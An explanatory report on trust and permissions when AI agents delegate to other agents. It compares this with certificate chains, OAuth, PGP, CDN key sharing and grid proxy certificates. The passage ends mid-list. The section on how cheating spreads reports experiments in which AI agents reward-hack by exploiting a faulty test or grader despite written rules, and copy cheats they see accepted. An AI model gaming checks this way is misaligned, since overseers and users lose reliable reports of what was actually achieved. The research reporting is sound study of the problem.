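# Trust, permissions and liability when AI agents delegate to other AI agents

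## How certificate chains and agent delegation work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software, for example to search, send messages, edit files or buy things. Agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, which may hand parts on again. Each handover is a delegation, in which one party, the delegator, gives another, the delegate, authority to act on its behalf within stated limits. If the delegator got its own authority from someone else, the handover is a subdelegation. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the whole chain acts.

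Delegation between AI agents raises questions about how much permission each delegate should get, how long it should last, who can revoke it, and who is responsible when something goes wrong several links away from the principal. Agent chains are too new to have much of a track record on these questions, but the web has relied on a related arrangement since the 1990s. When a browser connects to a bank or a shop, it checks that it has reached the right site by following a chain of digital certificates, each of which depends on the one above it. The certificates, issuers, rules and checking software together make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI. How far its lessons apply to agents depends on what the two kinds of chain have in common.

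### Keys, signatures and certificates

A PKI starts from two matching numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner can give to anybody. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature, s = Sign(private key, m), which is a number that depends on both the key and the message m. Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(public key, m, s), which returns "true" only if the matching private key produced s and nobody has changed m since. Working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long with present methods, so the owner can share the public key without enabling others to forge signatures.

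The stranger still has to know whose public key it is. A fraudster can generate a key pair in a moment and send out the public half with a bank's name on it. A certificate guards against this by stating that a given public key belongs to a given name. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates.

The usual certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988, and its third version from 1996. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies how internet software should use the format. A certificate contains the subject's name and public key, the name of the CA that issued it, a serial number, and start and end dates. Version 3 added extensions, which can limit what the subject may do with the key. The CA signs all of these fields, so any tampering would invalidate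 the signature. Certificates can therefore be sent over insecure networks and stored on untrusted servers.

A browser needs the CA's public key to check that signature, but it starts with only a limited number of CA keys. These come in a root store, the list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts without further proof. A root CA typically signs a certificate authorizing an intermediate CA to sign website certificates, rather than signing them itself. The browser can then use the root key it already has to verify the intermediate's key, and use the intermediate's key to verify the website's.

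No other certificate in the chain verifies the root. According to Cooper and colleagues, software trusts a root's key because the key arrived by some trustworthy route outside the chain, for example with the browser. An earlier 1993 scheme for secure email put a single authority at the top of every chain. The 2008 standard has no single top authority and leaves the choice of roots to each system as a "local decision".

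### What a browser checks at each link

Take an imaginary site, shop.example, with a certificate from an intermediate CA that in turn has its certificate from a root. The browser already holds the root's key, so it has two certificates to examine, and it works downwards from the root. In the procedure that Cooper and colleagues describe, the software checks five things about each certificate:

1. The signature is valid under the public key of the CA one step up.
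2. The current time falls between the start date and the end date.
3. The CA has not revoked the certificate, which means withdrawn it before it expires.
4. The issuer's name on the certificate matches the name of the CA one step up.
5. The names on the certificate fall within any limits that CAs further up have set.

The intermediate's certificate must pass further tests because another certificate depends on it. An extension must mark its subject as a CA. If the certificate lists permitted uses for the key, signing certificates must be one of them. The software also counts the link against any depth limit, which caps how many further links may follow. It then uses the name and public key from this certificate to test the next one. If any check fails, the software stops and treats the chain as invalid. It does the same if a certificate contains an extension marked "critical" that it does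 not understand, so a CA can impose a new kind of restriction without older software ignoring it.

The test for permission to sign is needed because a valid key and a proven name do not give their holder the right to vouch for others. Suppose that the operators of shop.example use their own private key to sign a certificate for bank.example. The chain now has three certificates, all with mathematically correct signatures and current dates. The browser will still reject it, because the shop's certificate does not mark the shop as a CA.

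As an example of the fifth check, suppose a CA issues an intermediate a certificate that limits it to names under example.com. The intermediate can then vouch for www.example.com but not for example.net. To enforce this down a longer chain, the software keeps a set of permitted names and, at each link, narrows it to those the new certificate also allows. If the intermediate issued another CA a certificate limited to example.net, no permitted names would remain, and that CA could not vouch for any web address. Name limits are optional. A certificate without them leaves the set unchanged, and if no certificate in the chain has them, the CAs in it can vouch for any name unless the checking software sets its own limits.

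After validating the chain, the browser compares the requested address with the names on the site's certificate. The site must also sign data from the current connection to prove that it holds the matching private key. The user then knows only that the connection leads to whoever holds the key that a trusted CA has tied to the name shop.example. The shop may still be dishonest or about to go bankrupt. A valid chain also doesn't settle what a CA owes to someone who relied on a mistaken certificate. Cooper and colleagues state that their standard prescribes no legally binding duties, and they advise users to read a CA's policy before relying on its certificates.

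### Agents, sub-agents and the credentials they carry

The vocabulary for agents is less settled, but *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) offers usable definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it. The draft defines an agent as running software whose behaviour depends at least partly on a non-deterministic decision process, typically a large language model, so the same request may lead to different actions on different occasions. A sub-agent is an agent called by another agent, rather than one that takes its task directly from a user. The two differ only in position, so a program that books hotels may be a sub-agent in one job and take its task from a person in the next.

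*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, arranges the parties in five layers. The human user is at the top. The second layer is the operator, the organisation that sets the agent up, chooses its model and tools, and supplies its credentials. The third is the orchestrating agent, which interprets the task, splits it up and decides who does what. The fourth is its sub-agents, and the fifth is the tools and services that carry out the operations, such as databases, mailboxes and payment systems. The survey cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, found in public repositories for just one standard for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol.

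A service normally requires an agent to present a credential. The simplest is an API key, a secret string that the service issues to an account holder, whose software sends it with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands that a service offers to other programs.) Anyone who has the key can gain access. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an attacker who has taken over the machine it runs on. The key usually gives access to a whole account or service, and has no built-in link to a particular task or to the person who requested that task. People have to revoke keys manually, and they do so irregularly.

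The main alternative is OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a person's data on another. Before OAuth, people who wanted this often had to hand over their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The outside program had to store the password, often in readable form. It gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others. A break-in at any of the programs exposed the password and all the data it protected.

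OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a specific set of permissions (its scope) and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. When the printing service asks for access, she logs in to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, so the printing service never sees her password. The authorisation server then issues a token, which the printing service presents to the photo site. The photo site checks the token and, if it is valid, releases the photos. Some tokens are reference numbers that the photo site uses to look up the permission. Others contain the permission itself and a signature, and the site can check them much as a browser checks a certificate.

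The woman is the principal, the printing service is her delegate, and the photo site is the relying party, the service or person that checks a certificate or permission and acts on it. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same scheme to agents, putting the agent in the place of the printing service. The industry seems to be heading the same way. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes covering agents with OAuth and other existing standards rather than inventing a new protocol. Its six authors work for companies that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and an IETF working group has since adopted their draft as a basis for its own.

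Hardt's basic procedure fits agents imperfectly in two ways. First, a photo-printing service runs a fixed program, so the woman can more or less foresee what it will do with her photos, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes, partly from material it comes across. Second, the procedure allows for only one program between the owner and the service that stores her photos. It makes no provision for the printing service to pass the job to a second printer, and the second to a third.

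### Authentication and authorisation

Certificates are used for authentication, which establishes who someone is, and access tokens for authorisation, which settles what they may do. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by checking a passport, then authorises the guest to enter room 212 until Friday noon by issuing a key card. Surapani and colleagues stress that authentication does not imply authorisation. A service may identify for certain which agent sent a request and still be unable to determine whether the agent may make it.

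A website's certificate ties a key to a name, which is a matter of authentication, while delegation to an agent is a matter of authorisation. This difference is the main reason to be cautious about applying lessons from one to the other. A rule that works for names may not work for permissions, so each comparison has to be judged separately. Software can check whether a certificate's name matches the address in the browser by comparing two strings. Permissions are harder to define. Surapani and colleagues observe that a typical OAuth scope, such as "email.send", does not specify the recipient, the content or the task for which the user wanted an email sent. A user who tells an agent to "summarize and send the report" has stated a goal, which a person or a program still has to turn into limits that a machine can check.

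In a certificate chain, the closest counterpart to an agent that hands on part of its task is an intermediate certificate authority (CA). The website at the end of the chain is a poor counterpart. An intermediate CA's certificate ties a key to a name, but it also gives its holder the power to sign certificates that browsers will accept. The certificate can limit which names the holder may certify and how many further CAs may follow in the chain, and the CA above can withdraw the power. This is delegation in the full sense, and when the intermediate CA certifies another CA, it subdelegates. However, a CA passes on only this one kind of power, whereas an agent may have to pass on permission to read a calendar, spend money and send messages within a single task.

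### A flight booked through three agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz show with an example how these pieces fit together, and how they can all work yet produce a bad result. A user asks an AI agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a second agent, run by a booking agency, which contacts a third, run by an airline. The agents book a non-cancellable business-class ticket.

The traveller is the user and the principal of the whole chain. The traveller delegates to the personal agent, which a company (the provider) presumably supplies. The personal agent subdelegates to the agency's agent, which subdelegates to the airline's agent. The airline is also the relying party, because it issues the ticket based on the request it receives.

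Authentication could work perfectly at every step here without preventing the mistake. The personal agent can verify by certificate that it has reached the real agency, and the agency's agent can do the same with the airline. Authorisation through typical OAuth scopes might not have prevented the mistake either. If the traveller had approved a token with permission to make bookings, that token would also have allowed a business-class booking. The airline's software could have enforced the word "cheap" in the traveller's instruction only if someone had turned it into a price ceiling or a fare class.

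The personal agent may have left the price out when it passed the request on, the agency's agent may have altered the request before forwarding it, or the airline's agent may have ignored a correct request. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the traveller cannot tell which agent was at fault, and so does not know where to ask for a refund. They propose that each party keep audit records that an outsider could later link together.

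The example differs from a certificate chain in who does the checking. A browser checks certificates for the user, who would lose out if the site were fake. In the flight booking, the airline checks the permission, but the traveller bears the loss. The airline has reason to make sure the ticket will be paid for, but less reason to ask whether the traveller wanted a cheaper one. The agency may have a similar incentive if it earns more on expensive fares. Both companies' agents act for the traveller in this chain while also working for a seller.

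## When trust passes from one link to the next

In the flight example, the traveller chose only the personal agent, so the traveller's trust would have to extend to two further agents that the traveller may not know about. Designers of computer systems have often assumed that trust carries over in this way.

Trust is transitive if, whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, A also trusts C. Some other relations, such as "is taller than", are transitive in the same way, but "is a friend of" is not.

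*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) defines trust through a case in which Alice acts as if Bob will respect her interests, although he could harm her instead. On this definition, trust requires risk and differs from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. But Alice need not trust either of them if she can check their work. Suppose Bob certifies that Alice's software is secure and leaves the tests to Carol. If the tests are public, Alice can run them herself to find out whether Bob was right.

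The traveller relied on the airline's agent in this sense. If the personal agent had shown the fare class and price before paying, the traveller could have caught the mistake without trusting anyone further down the chain. How much trust a delegation needs therefore depends partly on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that a delegator can hand over a mathematical proof with little trust, because software can check the result. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it requires either a highly trustworthy delegate or expensive supervision.

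### Trust to act and trust to vouch

Trust also has a scope. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) gives the example of Alice, who trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob, who trusts Eric to fix his car. That doesn't mean Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car. She has reason to take her car to Eric only if she trusts Bob to know a good mechanic and to give his honest opinion. Jøsang calls this kind of trust in Bob referral trust, and trust in Eric's repair work functional trust.

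An agent can deserve trust to do a task without deserving trust to vouch for others. It may be excellent at comparing fares but poor at telling a real booking agency from a fake one. A long record of good bookings is evidence of the first skill but only weak evidence of the second. Browsers enforce the same distinction when they accept a shop's certificate for the shop's own name but reject any certificate that the shop signs for a bank.

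An agent that subdelegates has to judge what other agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues call matching trust to a delegate's real abilities "trust calibration", and they point out that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent choose its delegates, even if it does its own work well.

### The argument for transitivity

"A trusts B, and B trusts C, so A should trust C" sounds reasonable partly because listeners fill in what it leaves out. Spelled out, it needs at least four premises:

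1. A trusts B to vouch for others, as well as to act.
2. B trusts C to do the particular thing that A wants done.
3. B has told A so, honestly.
4. B's reasons for trusting C also apply to A.

Agent chains can easily break the third premise, since the personal agent may never tell the traveller which agency it picked. The fourth can fail even when everyone is honest. In Christianson's example, Bob trusts Carol to service his car and recommends her garage to Alice, who trusts his recommendations. Bob doesn't know that Carol gives him excellent service because she wants to go out with him. Alice gets a worse deal, although Bob was right to trust Carol and told Alice the truth. Similarly, a booking agency could offer good fares to a company testing it and worse ones to that company's customers.

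Some writers have tried to prove that trust is transitive without such extra premises. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue that these proofs typically rest on unacceptable logical assumptions. Their main worry is that, in practice, automatic transitivity would let B, without A's consent or even knowledge, add to the list of parties A trusts.

Christianson's later paper reconstructs one such proof to find the faulty step. It takes "A trusts B about X" to mean that if A believes that B says X, then A believes X. Suppose that A trusts B about X, that A knows B trusts C about X, and that A hears C say X. According to the proof, B would believe X if B had heard the same thing, because B trusts C, and A should therefore believe X too, because A trusts B's judgement. One sign of a fault is that the proof never uses A's trust in B's honesty, so it would work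 equally well if B were a liar. The faulty step is the assumption that C would tell B what C told A.

In one counterexample, Carol keeps the backup copy of Bob's cryptographic key. She is about to be cut off while Bob is offline, so she must either publish the key, so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can. She destroys it, then asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob will understand from this message that the key is gone. But if Alice trusts Carol because Bob does, she now falsely believes that the string is Bob's key. Bob has not betrayed Alice's trust, because he has told her nothing.

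Although contrived, the example shows that transitivity doesn't follow from the meaning of trust. A may often have good reason to trust C, but A needs evidence for the missing premises, which B's trust in C does not provide.

Even where all four premises hold, the task may change as it passes down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without question. They write that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current models. A small misunderstanding of what the principal wanted can then pass through every link, because each request looks harmless to the agent that receives it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person, even when a request breaks no rule.

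### Levels, introducers and discounts

Maurer, in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996), turned the distinction between acting and vouching into rules that a computer can apply. Alice starts with some public keys that she believes to be genuine and some parties that she trusts. She collects certificates, in which X states that a key belongs to Y, and recommendations, in which X states that Y is trustworthy. Two rules let her draw conclusions:

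- If Alice has X's genuine key, trusts X at level 1 and holds X's certificate for Y's key, she can accept Y's key as genuine.
- If Alice has X's genuine key, trusts X at level i + 1 and holds X's level-i recommendation of Y, she can trust Y at level i.

In Maurer's model, level 1 is trust to certify keys, level 2 is trust to recommend certifiers, level 3 is trust to recommend those who recommend certifiers, and so on. Suppose X has certified Y's key, and Y has certified Bob's. If Alice trusts only X, and only at level 1, she can accept Y's key but not Bob's, because she has no grounds for trusting Y's certificates. To accept Bob's key, she must either decide for herself that Y is careful, or trust X at level 2 and have X's recommendation of Y. If there are k certifiers in a row and she initially trusts only the nearest, she must trust that one at level k. Maurer thought that trust "fades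 out very quickly" along such a path, and that a reasonable system would use only a few levels.

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, was stricter. Its users sign one another's keys instead of relying on CAs, and each user decides whose signatures count as evidence that a key is genuine. Zimmermann (1992), PGP's creator, objected when people described this system as transitive. If Alice trusts Bob to certify keys, and Bob trusts Charlie to do so, it does not follow in PGP that Alice should trust Charlie. GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, keeps a user's trust settings in a separate database, according to GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*. If Alice exports Blake's key for a friend, the export does not include how much she trusts Blake to certify other keys.

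Later software relaxed this a little. As the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains, a user can sign a key at level 1 to make its owner a trusted introducer, or at level 2 to make the owner a "meta-introducer" who can appoint introducers. These settings correspond roughly to Maurer's first two levels. Users can also assign a number from 0 to 120 for how much the other person's certifications should count, according to Sequoia PGP, another program that follows the same standard.

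Once trust comes in degrees, a user needs a way to work out how much survives each handover. In an earlier work than the one with the mechanic, Jøsang's *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* represents an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Let (b₁, d₁, u₁) be Alice's opinion of Bob as a recommender, and (b₂, d₂, u₂) Bob's opinion of Eric as a mechanic. The usual discounting rule gives Alice this opinion of Eric:

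b = b₁b₂, d = b₁d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

If both opinions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the result is (0.64, 0.08, 0.28). Adding another recommender of the same quality lowers belief to about 0.51 and raises uncertainty to about 0.42. Most of the lost belief becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief. That makes sense, because praise from an unreliable adviser is no evidence that Eric is a bad mechanic.

Jøsang adds that people should normally base recommendations on first-hand experience, not on other recommendations. Otherwise one person's experience can reach Alice by several routes, and she may count it more than once. Agents that choose delegates by asking other agents would face the same problem. All these methods also need somebody to supply the ratings. Maurer conceded that having to assign precise numbers was a drawback of his model.

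### Any trusted CA can vouch for any site

In the web PKI, users don't make these decisions. Browser and operating system makers choose the root CAs, root CAs choose intermediates, and the user's browser accepts those choices. In Maurer's terms, a certificate that marks its subject as a CA combines a statement about a key with a recommendation.

Unless somebody has imposed name limits, every one of these CAs can vouch for any website. So a bank gains little protection from choosing the most careful CA, because an attacker can seek a false certificate in the bank's name from the most careless one, and CAs have issued false certificates before. According to the Columbia University lecture slide *Transitive Trust*, a trust graph is only as secure as its weakest link, and A often does not know that the link exists. Suppose a browser trusts 100 CAs, and each has a 99.9% chance of issuing no false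 certificates in a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of the 100 issues one that year is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Christianson considers trust in a whole tree of CAs "hopelessly risky" because it exposes users to CAs they have never heard of. This seems too harsh for the web, where the design also has large advantages. A browser can connect safely to a shop its user has never visited, without any earlier arrangement. Because the shop can get its certificate from any trusted CA, and switch if that CA raises its prices or turns it away, no single authority decides who may have a secure website.

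The design is also simple. A browser needs one list of roots and one checking procedure, and the user does nothing. PGP's approach gives users more control, but few shoppers would want to rate introducers before buying something. A CA would also struggle to sell a graded certificate, such as one stating that a key was 90% likely to be genuine. Christianson notes that webs of trust like PGP's can have similar problems when users pass keys on, so abandoning the hierarchy would not have removed the risk.

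An open market of agents could have the same weakness. If any approved agent could bring in any other agent for any task, the whole market would be only as safe as the least careful approved agent.

### Five links at 98%

Suppose that each of five agents in a chain does its part properly 98% of the time, and that one failure anywhere spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five behave well is

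0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

If each agent fails one time in fifty, a chain of five agents succeeds about 90% of the time. The success rate falls to 82% with ten agents and 67% with twenty. For a five-agent chain to succeed 99% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Independence means that one agent's failure gives no information about whether the others will fail. This is doubtful for agents that run on the same model, because they share training and probably many blind spots. A misleading web page that fools one is likely to fool the next. Maurer raised a similar problem in 1996, observing that the trustworthiness of two CAs in the same organisation may not be independent.

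Shared blind spots may raise the 90% figure, which assumes that the agents fail independently, and do not lower it much. If all five agents failed on exactly the same jobs, the chain would succeed 98% of the time. In the worst case, where no two agents ever failed on the same job, it would still succeed 90% of the time, about the same as in the independent case.

When agents tend to fail on the same jobs, the main harm is that they become worse at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose one agent does a job and another reviews it, and each fails on 2% of jobs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.04% of jobs, or one in 2,500. If they always fail on the same jobs, both fail on 2%, and the reviewer catches nothing. One of Maurer's examples also shows how a shared point of failure weakens the benefit of a second source. Two separate certificate paths would give Alice confidence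 of 0.50 and 0.61 in a key on their own, and 0.81 together. When both paths have to run through one further certifier, her confidence in the final key drops to 0.54.

Copying causes a different problem because it can change the 98%. An agent that can see what other agents have done may fail far more often than it did when it was tested alone.

### How cheating spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on copying. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain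 if they could not complete the task. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the problem, or cheat.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

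A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may be less resistant, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

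Agents often broke a written rule against cheating after seeing an example of someone breaking it, even when the cheat had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A warning in the team chat helped a lot if the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating. If the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid attributes this to agents taking acceptance as permission, which some of them gave as their reason. The record also showed them a method that worked, which may be why so many copied rejected cheats.

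Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without being planted. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

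Vaid's agents were teammates that did not delegate to one another, so the experiments cannot show whether a delegate copies its delegator or whether misbehaviour grows as a delegation chain gets longer. But they show that a failure rate measured on agents working alone can be badly wrong for agents that read one another's work, as delegates often do when they receive earlier drafts, code or logs.

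The test closest to a handover gave a more encouraging result. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much above the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Passing on a short summary instead of the full history may limit the spread of cheating, but the fresh agent in this test started a new problem, and a delegate often continues work on the same one.

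## Acting as someone and acting for someone

The simplest way for an agent to get services to accept its requests is to use the principal's own credential, as when somebody lends a friend a password. This is called impersonation, and the relying party cannot tell the agent from the principal. In delegation, the agent has its own identity and shows that the principal has authorised it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one access token for another, makes the same distinction. If A impersonates B, A appears to the service to be B. If B delegates to A, A appears as itself, acting on B's behalf. The difference is in who appears to be acting, not in how much they may do, so an impersonation token may still be limited to a few operations, a few minutes or a single use.

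*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares impersonation to sharing a secret code for a night club. A member who gives a friend the code cannot later shut the friend out without changing it, and the club cannot tell which of the two came in. The report counts an arrangement as delegation only if the delegator can revoke the delegate's access separately and the service can attribute use of that access to the delegate.

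### What the airline's log records

Suppose that in the flight example the personal agent passes the traveller's own access token to the agency's agent, which passes it to the airline's agent. The airline's log might then read:

```
14:03  traveller booked business class, non-cancellable
```

With delegation, it could read:

```
14:03  airline-agent, acting for traveller,
       via agency-agent and personal-agent,
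       booked business class, non-cancellable
```

The first entry is identical to one for a booking the traveller made in person, so if the traveller disputes the ticket, the airline's records don't show that software chose it. The second entry lists three agents, so the traveller at least knows which companies to ask, but it doesn't show which agent dropped the word "cheap".

A shared token also has the same drawback as a shared password. If it is stolen, the airline cannot block the thief without blocking the traveller and the other agents.

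Impersonation remains common because a program only has to pass on a token it already has. Bucci and colleagues argue that people also resort to it when a system blocks delegation or makes it slow. In their example, Bob has permission to read one of Alice's files and wants Carol to read it too, but only Alice can give Carol permission. If Alice is away, Bob might lend Carol his login or fetch the file for her. In both cases, the log shows only Bob. Similar workarounds became widespread on the web.

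### Private keys in other companies' hands

A content delivery network (CDN) is a set of servers around the world that keep copies of other organisations' websites, so that visitors can load pages from a nearby server. Many also absorb attacks that try to overwhelm a site with traffic. A visitor to shop.example may therefore connect to a CDN's server, but the browser still requires that server to prove it holds a private key certified for shop.example.

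The shop cannot sign a certificate for the CDN, because browsers accept certificates only from CAs. In theory it could become an intermediate CA, with a certificate limited to its own name, but Liang, Jiang and colleagues judged this impractical in *When HTTPS Meets CDN* (2014). Running a CA is a heavy burden for a website owner, and commercial CAs had little reason to take on the vetting and auditing. Some browsers also failed to enforce name limits. Of those they tested on Mac computers, only Firefox checked them.

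As a workaround, some site owners uploaded their certificate and private key to the CDN. Others let the CDN obtain a shared certificate, which listed the site's name alongside other customers' names and used the CDN's own key.

Liang and colleagues measured how common each was by looking for customers of 20 well-known CDN providers among the million most popular websites. They found 10,721 customer sites that responded over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, but only 3,350 presented a valid certificate. Of these, 2,152 (64%) had uploaded their keys and 1,198 used shared certificates. Most of the remaining sites sent visitors back to an unencrypted page or returned an error, but 1,637 served their normal content behind a browser warning.

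Shared certificates let a site keep its own key, but Liang and colleagues found that site owners could not easily take the authority back. They signed up a test site with the CDN Incapsula. About half an hour later, its CA emailed them for permission, and the site was available through the CDN within minutes of their reply. When they cancelled, Incapsula switched to a certificate without their site's name within an hour, but a month later the CA had still not revoked the old one. They also monitored the 1,198 sites for three months and saw 1,865 updates to shared certificates, but the CAs revoked none of the certificates the CDNs had abandoned. A dishonest CDN, or a thief who had stolen the key, could have posed as any site named on such a certificate until it expired.

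In *Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem* (2016), Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues looked beyond CDNs to all companies that host websites. They used 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015, which contained about 5.1 million valid website certificates. For each certificate, they compared the organisation it named with the owner of the internet address where they found it. If the two differed, they counted the private key as shared.

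By this measure, 76.5% of organisations had shared at least one key. An attacker who broke into one well-chosen hosting company could have obtained keys for 60.2% of the 1,000 most popular domains. Breaking into ten companies could have exposed keys for 45.3% of all domains in the study.

These figures are best read as upper estimates because they include customers who ran their own software on rented machines. Those customers never handed over their keys, though the hosting company could have accessed them. The break-in figures are also based on the assumption that an intruder would get every customer's key. The uploaded keys that Liang and colleagues counted are more direct evidence of deliberate sharing.

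Outside management did not always make security worse. Cangialosi and colleagues found that hosting companies reacted more slowly than site owners to keys that might have leaked, but more thoroughly. The larger problem was that visitors could not see that an outside company ran the server, because a certificate names the CA that issued it but need not name that company.

### A credential that lasts a week

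*Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) mentions two later proposals that avoid some of these problems. In one, Keyless TLS, the site keeps its private key and the CDN requests a signature from the site whenever a visitor connects, so the site's key server must always be reachable.

The other proposal, which Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues (2023), in *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS*, set out as an internet standard, needs no such contact. The CDN has its own key pair, and the site uses its private key to sign a short statement containing the CDN's public key and an expiry time. When a visitor connects, the CDN sends this delegated credential along with the site's certificate, and the browser makes these checks:

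1. The site's certificate is valid, by the usual procedure.
2. The certificate permits delegated credentials.
3. The credential has not expired, and has no more than seven days left.
4. The site's signature on the credential is valid.
5. The CDN holds the private key that matches the credential.

By default, a credential lasts at most seven days, though a standard for a particular use may change that limit. The limit is short because the site cannot revoke credentials individually. It must either wait for a credential to expire or revoke the certificate, which ends every credential that depends on it.

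The CDN can use its key to prove itself to visitors but not to sign another credential, so it cannot delegate to a second CDN. This works for a website because its owner can sign a credential for each CDN it hires. Under the same scheme, an agent that needed help from another agent would have to ask the principal for another credential or share its own key, and sharing the key would be impersonation again.

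A delegated credential also doesn't name the delegate, so the browser still shows shop.example and the visitor learns nothing about the CDN. The site's long-term key is safer, but from the visitor's side this still looks like impersonation. Barnes and colleagues warn that anyone who steals the CDN's key can pose as the site until the credential expires, so they advise sites to use these credentials only with parties they already have some reason to trust. A site also needs another method for browsers that don't support delegated credentials.

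### Proxy certificates on scientific grids

The closest precedent in PKI for subdelegation comes from scientific computing grids, which pool computers that belong to different universities and laboratories. A researcher might submit a job that waits in a queue until night, reads files at one laboratory, writes results at another and starts further jobs elsewhere. Each computer has to verify that the job is acting for the researcher, who may be offline.

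In 1997 the Globus Project, which developed software for grids, introduced a security system that handled this with proxy certificates. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*, turned the method into an internet standard. Two jobs in a row would use it as follows:

1. The first job generates a new key pair on the machine where it runs, and sends a request containing the public key to the user's software.
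2. The user's software signs a short-lived proxy certificate for that key, using the user's private key. The name on the certificate is the user's name with an extra part added.
3. The first job presents the user's certificate and its own proxy certificate to, say, a storage service, and proves that it holds the new private key.
4. When the first job needs a second one, the second job generates its own key pair and sends the first job a request.
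5. The first job signs a proxy certificate for the second, adding another part to the name.
6. The second job can then present the user's certificate and both proxy certificates.

With proxy certificates, no private key leaves its machine, and nobody has to contact a certificate authority. Tuecke and colleagues point out that the user does not need to know in advance which parties will take part, which is also true of most agent tasks. The holder of a proxy certificate can sign only further proxy certificates, and every name in the chain must begin with the original user's, so ordinary users cannot certify other people.

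The storage service validates the user's certificate in the usual way, then checks the signature, dates and name on each proxy certificate and any limit on the number of further links. Each issuer can also attach a policy that restricts what its delegate may do. The service must not grant a request on the basis of a policy it cannot interpret.

An issuer can also pass on all its rights, and Tuecke and colleagues write that such a proxy "effectively impersonates" the issuer. The mechanism was always close to both impersonation and delegation. In an earlier version of the document, Welch, Thompson and colleagues (2001) gave its purpose as "restricted impersonation", while the 2004 standard says "restricted proxying and delegation". Passing on all rights was convenient because a service could look up the user's name at the start of the chain and apply the user's existing permissions with little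 new software.

By 2004, according to Tuecke and colleagues, the Globus system was the dominant security system on grids worldwide. Large scientific projects had therefore shown that users could delegate through several machines without sharing keys, but the standard had weaknesses:

- It defined no way to revoke a proxy certificate, so users had to rely on short lifetimes.
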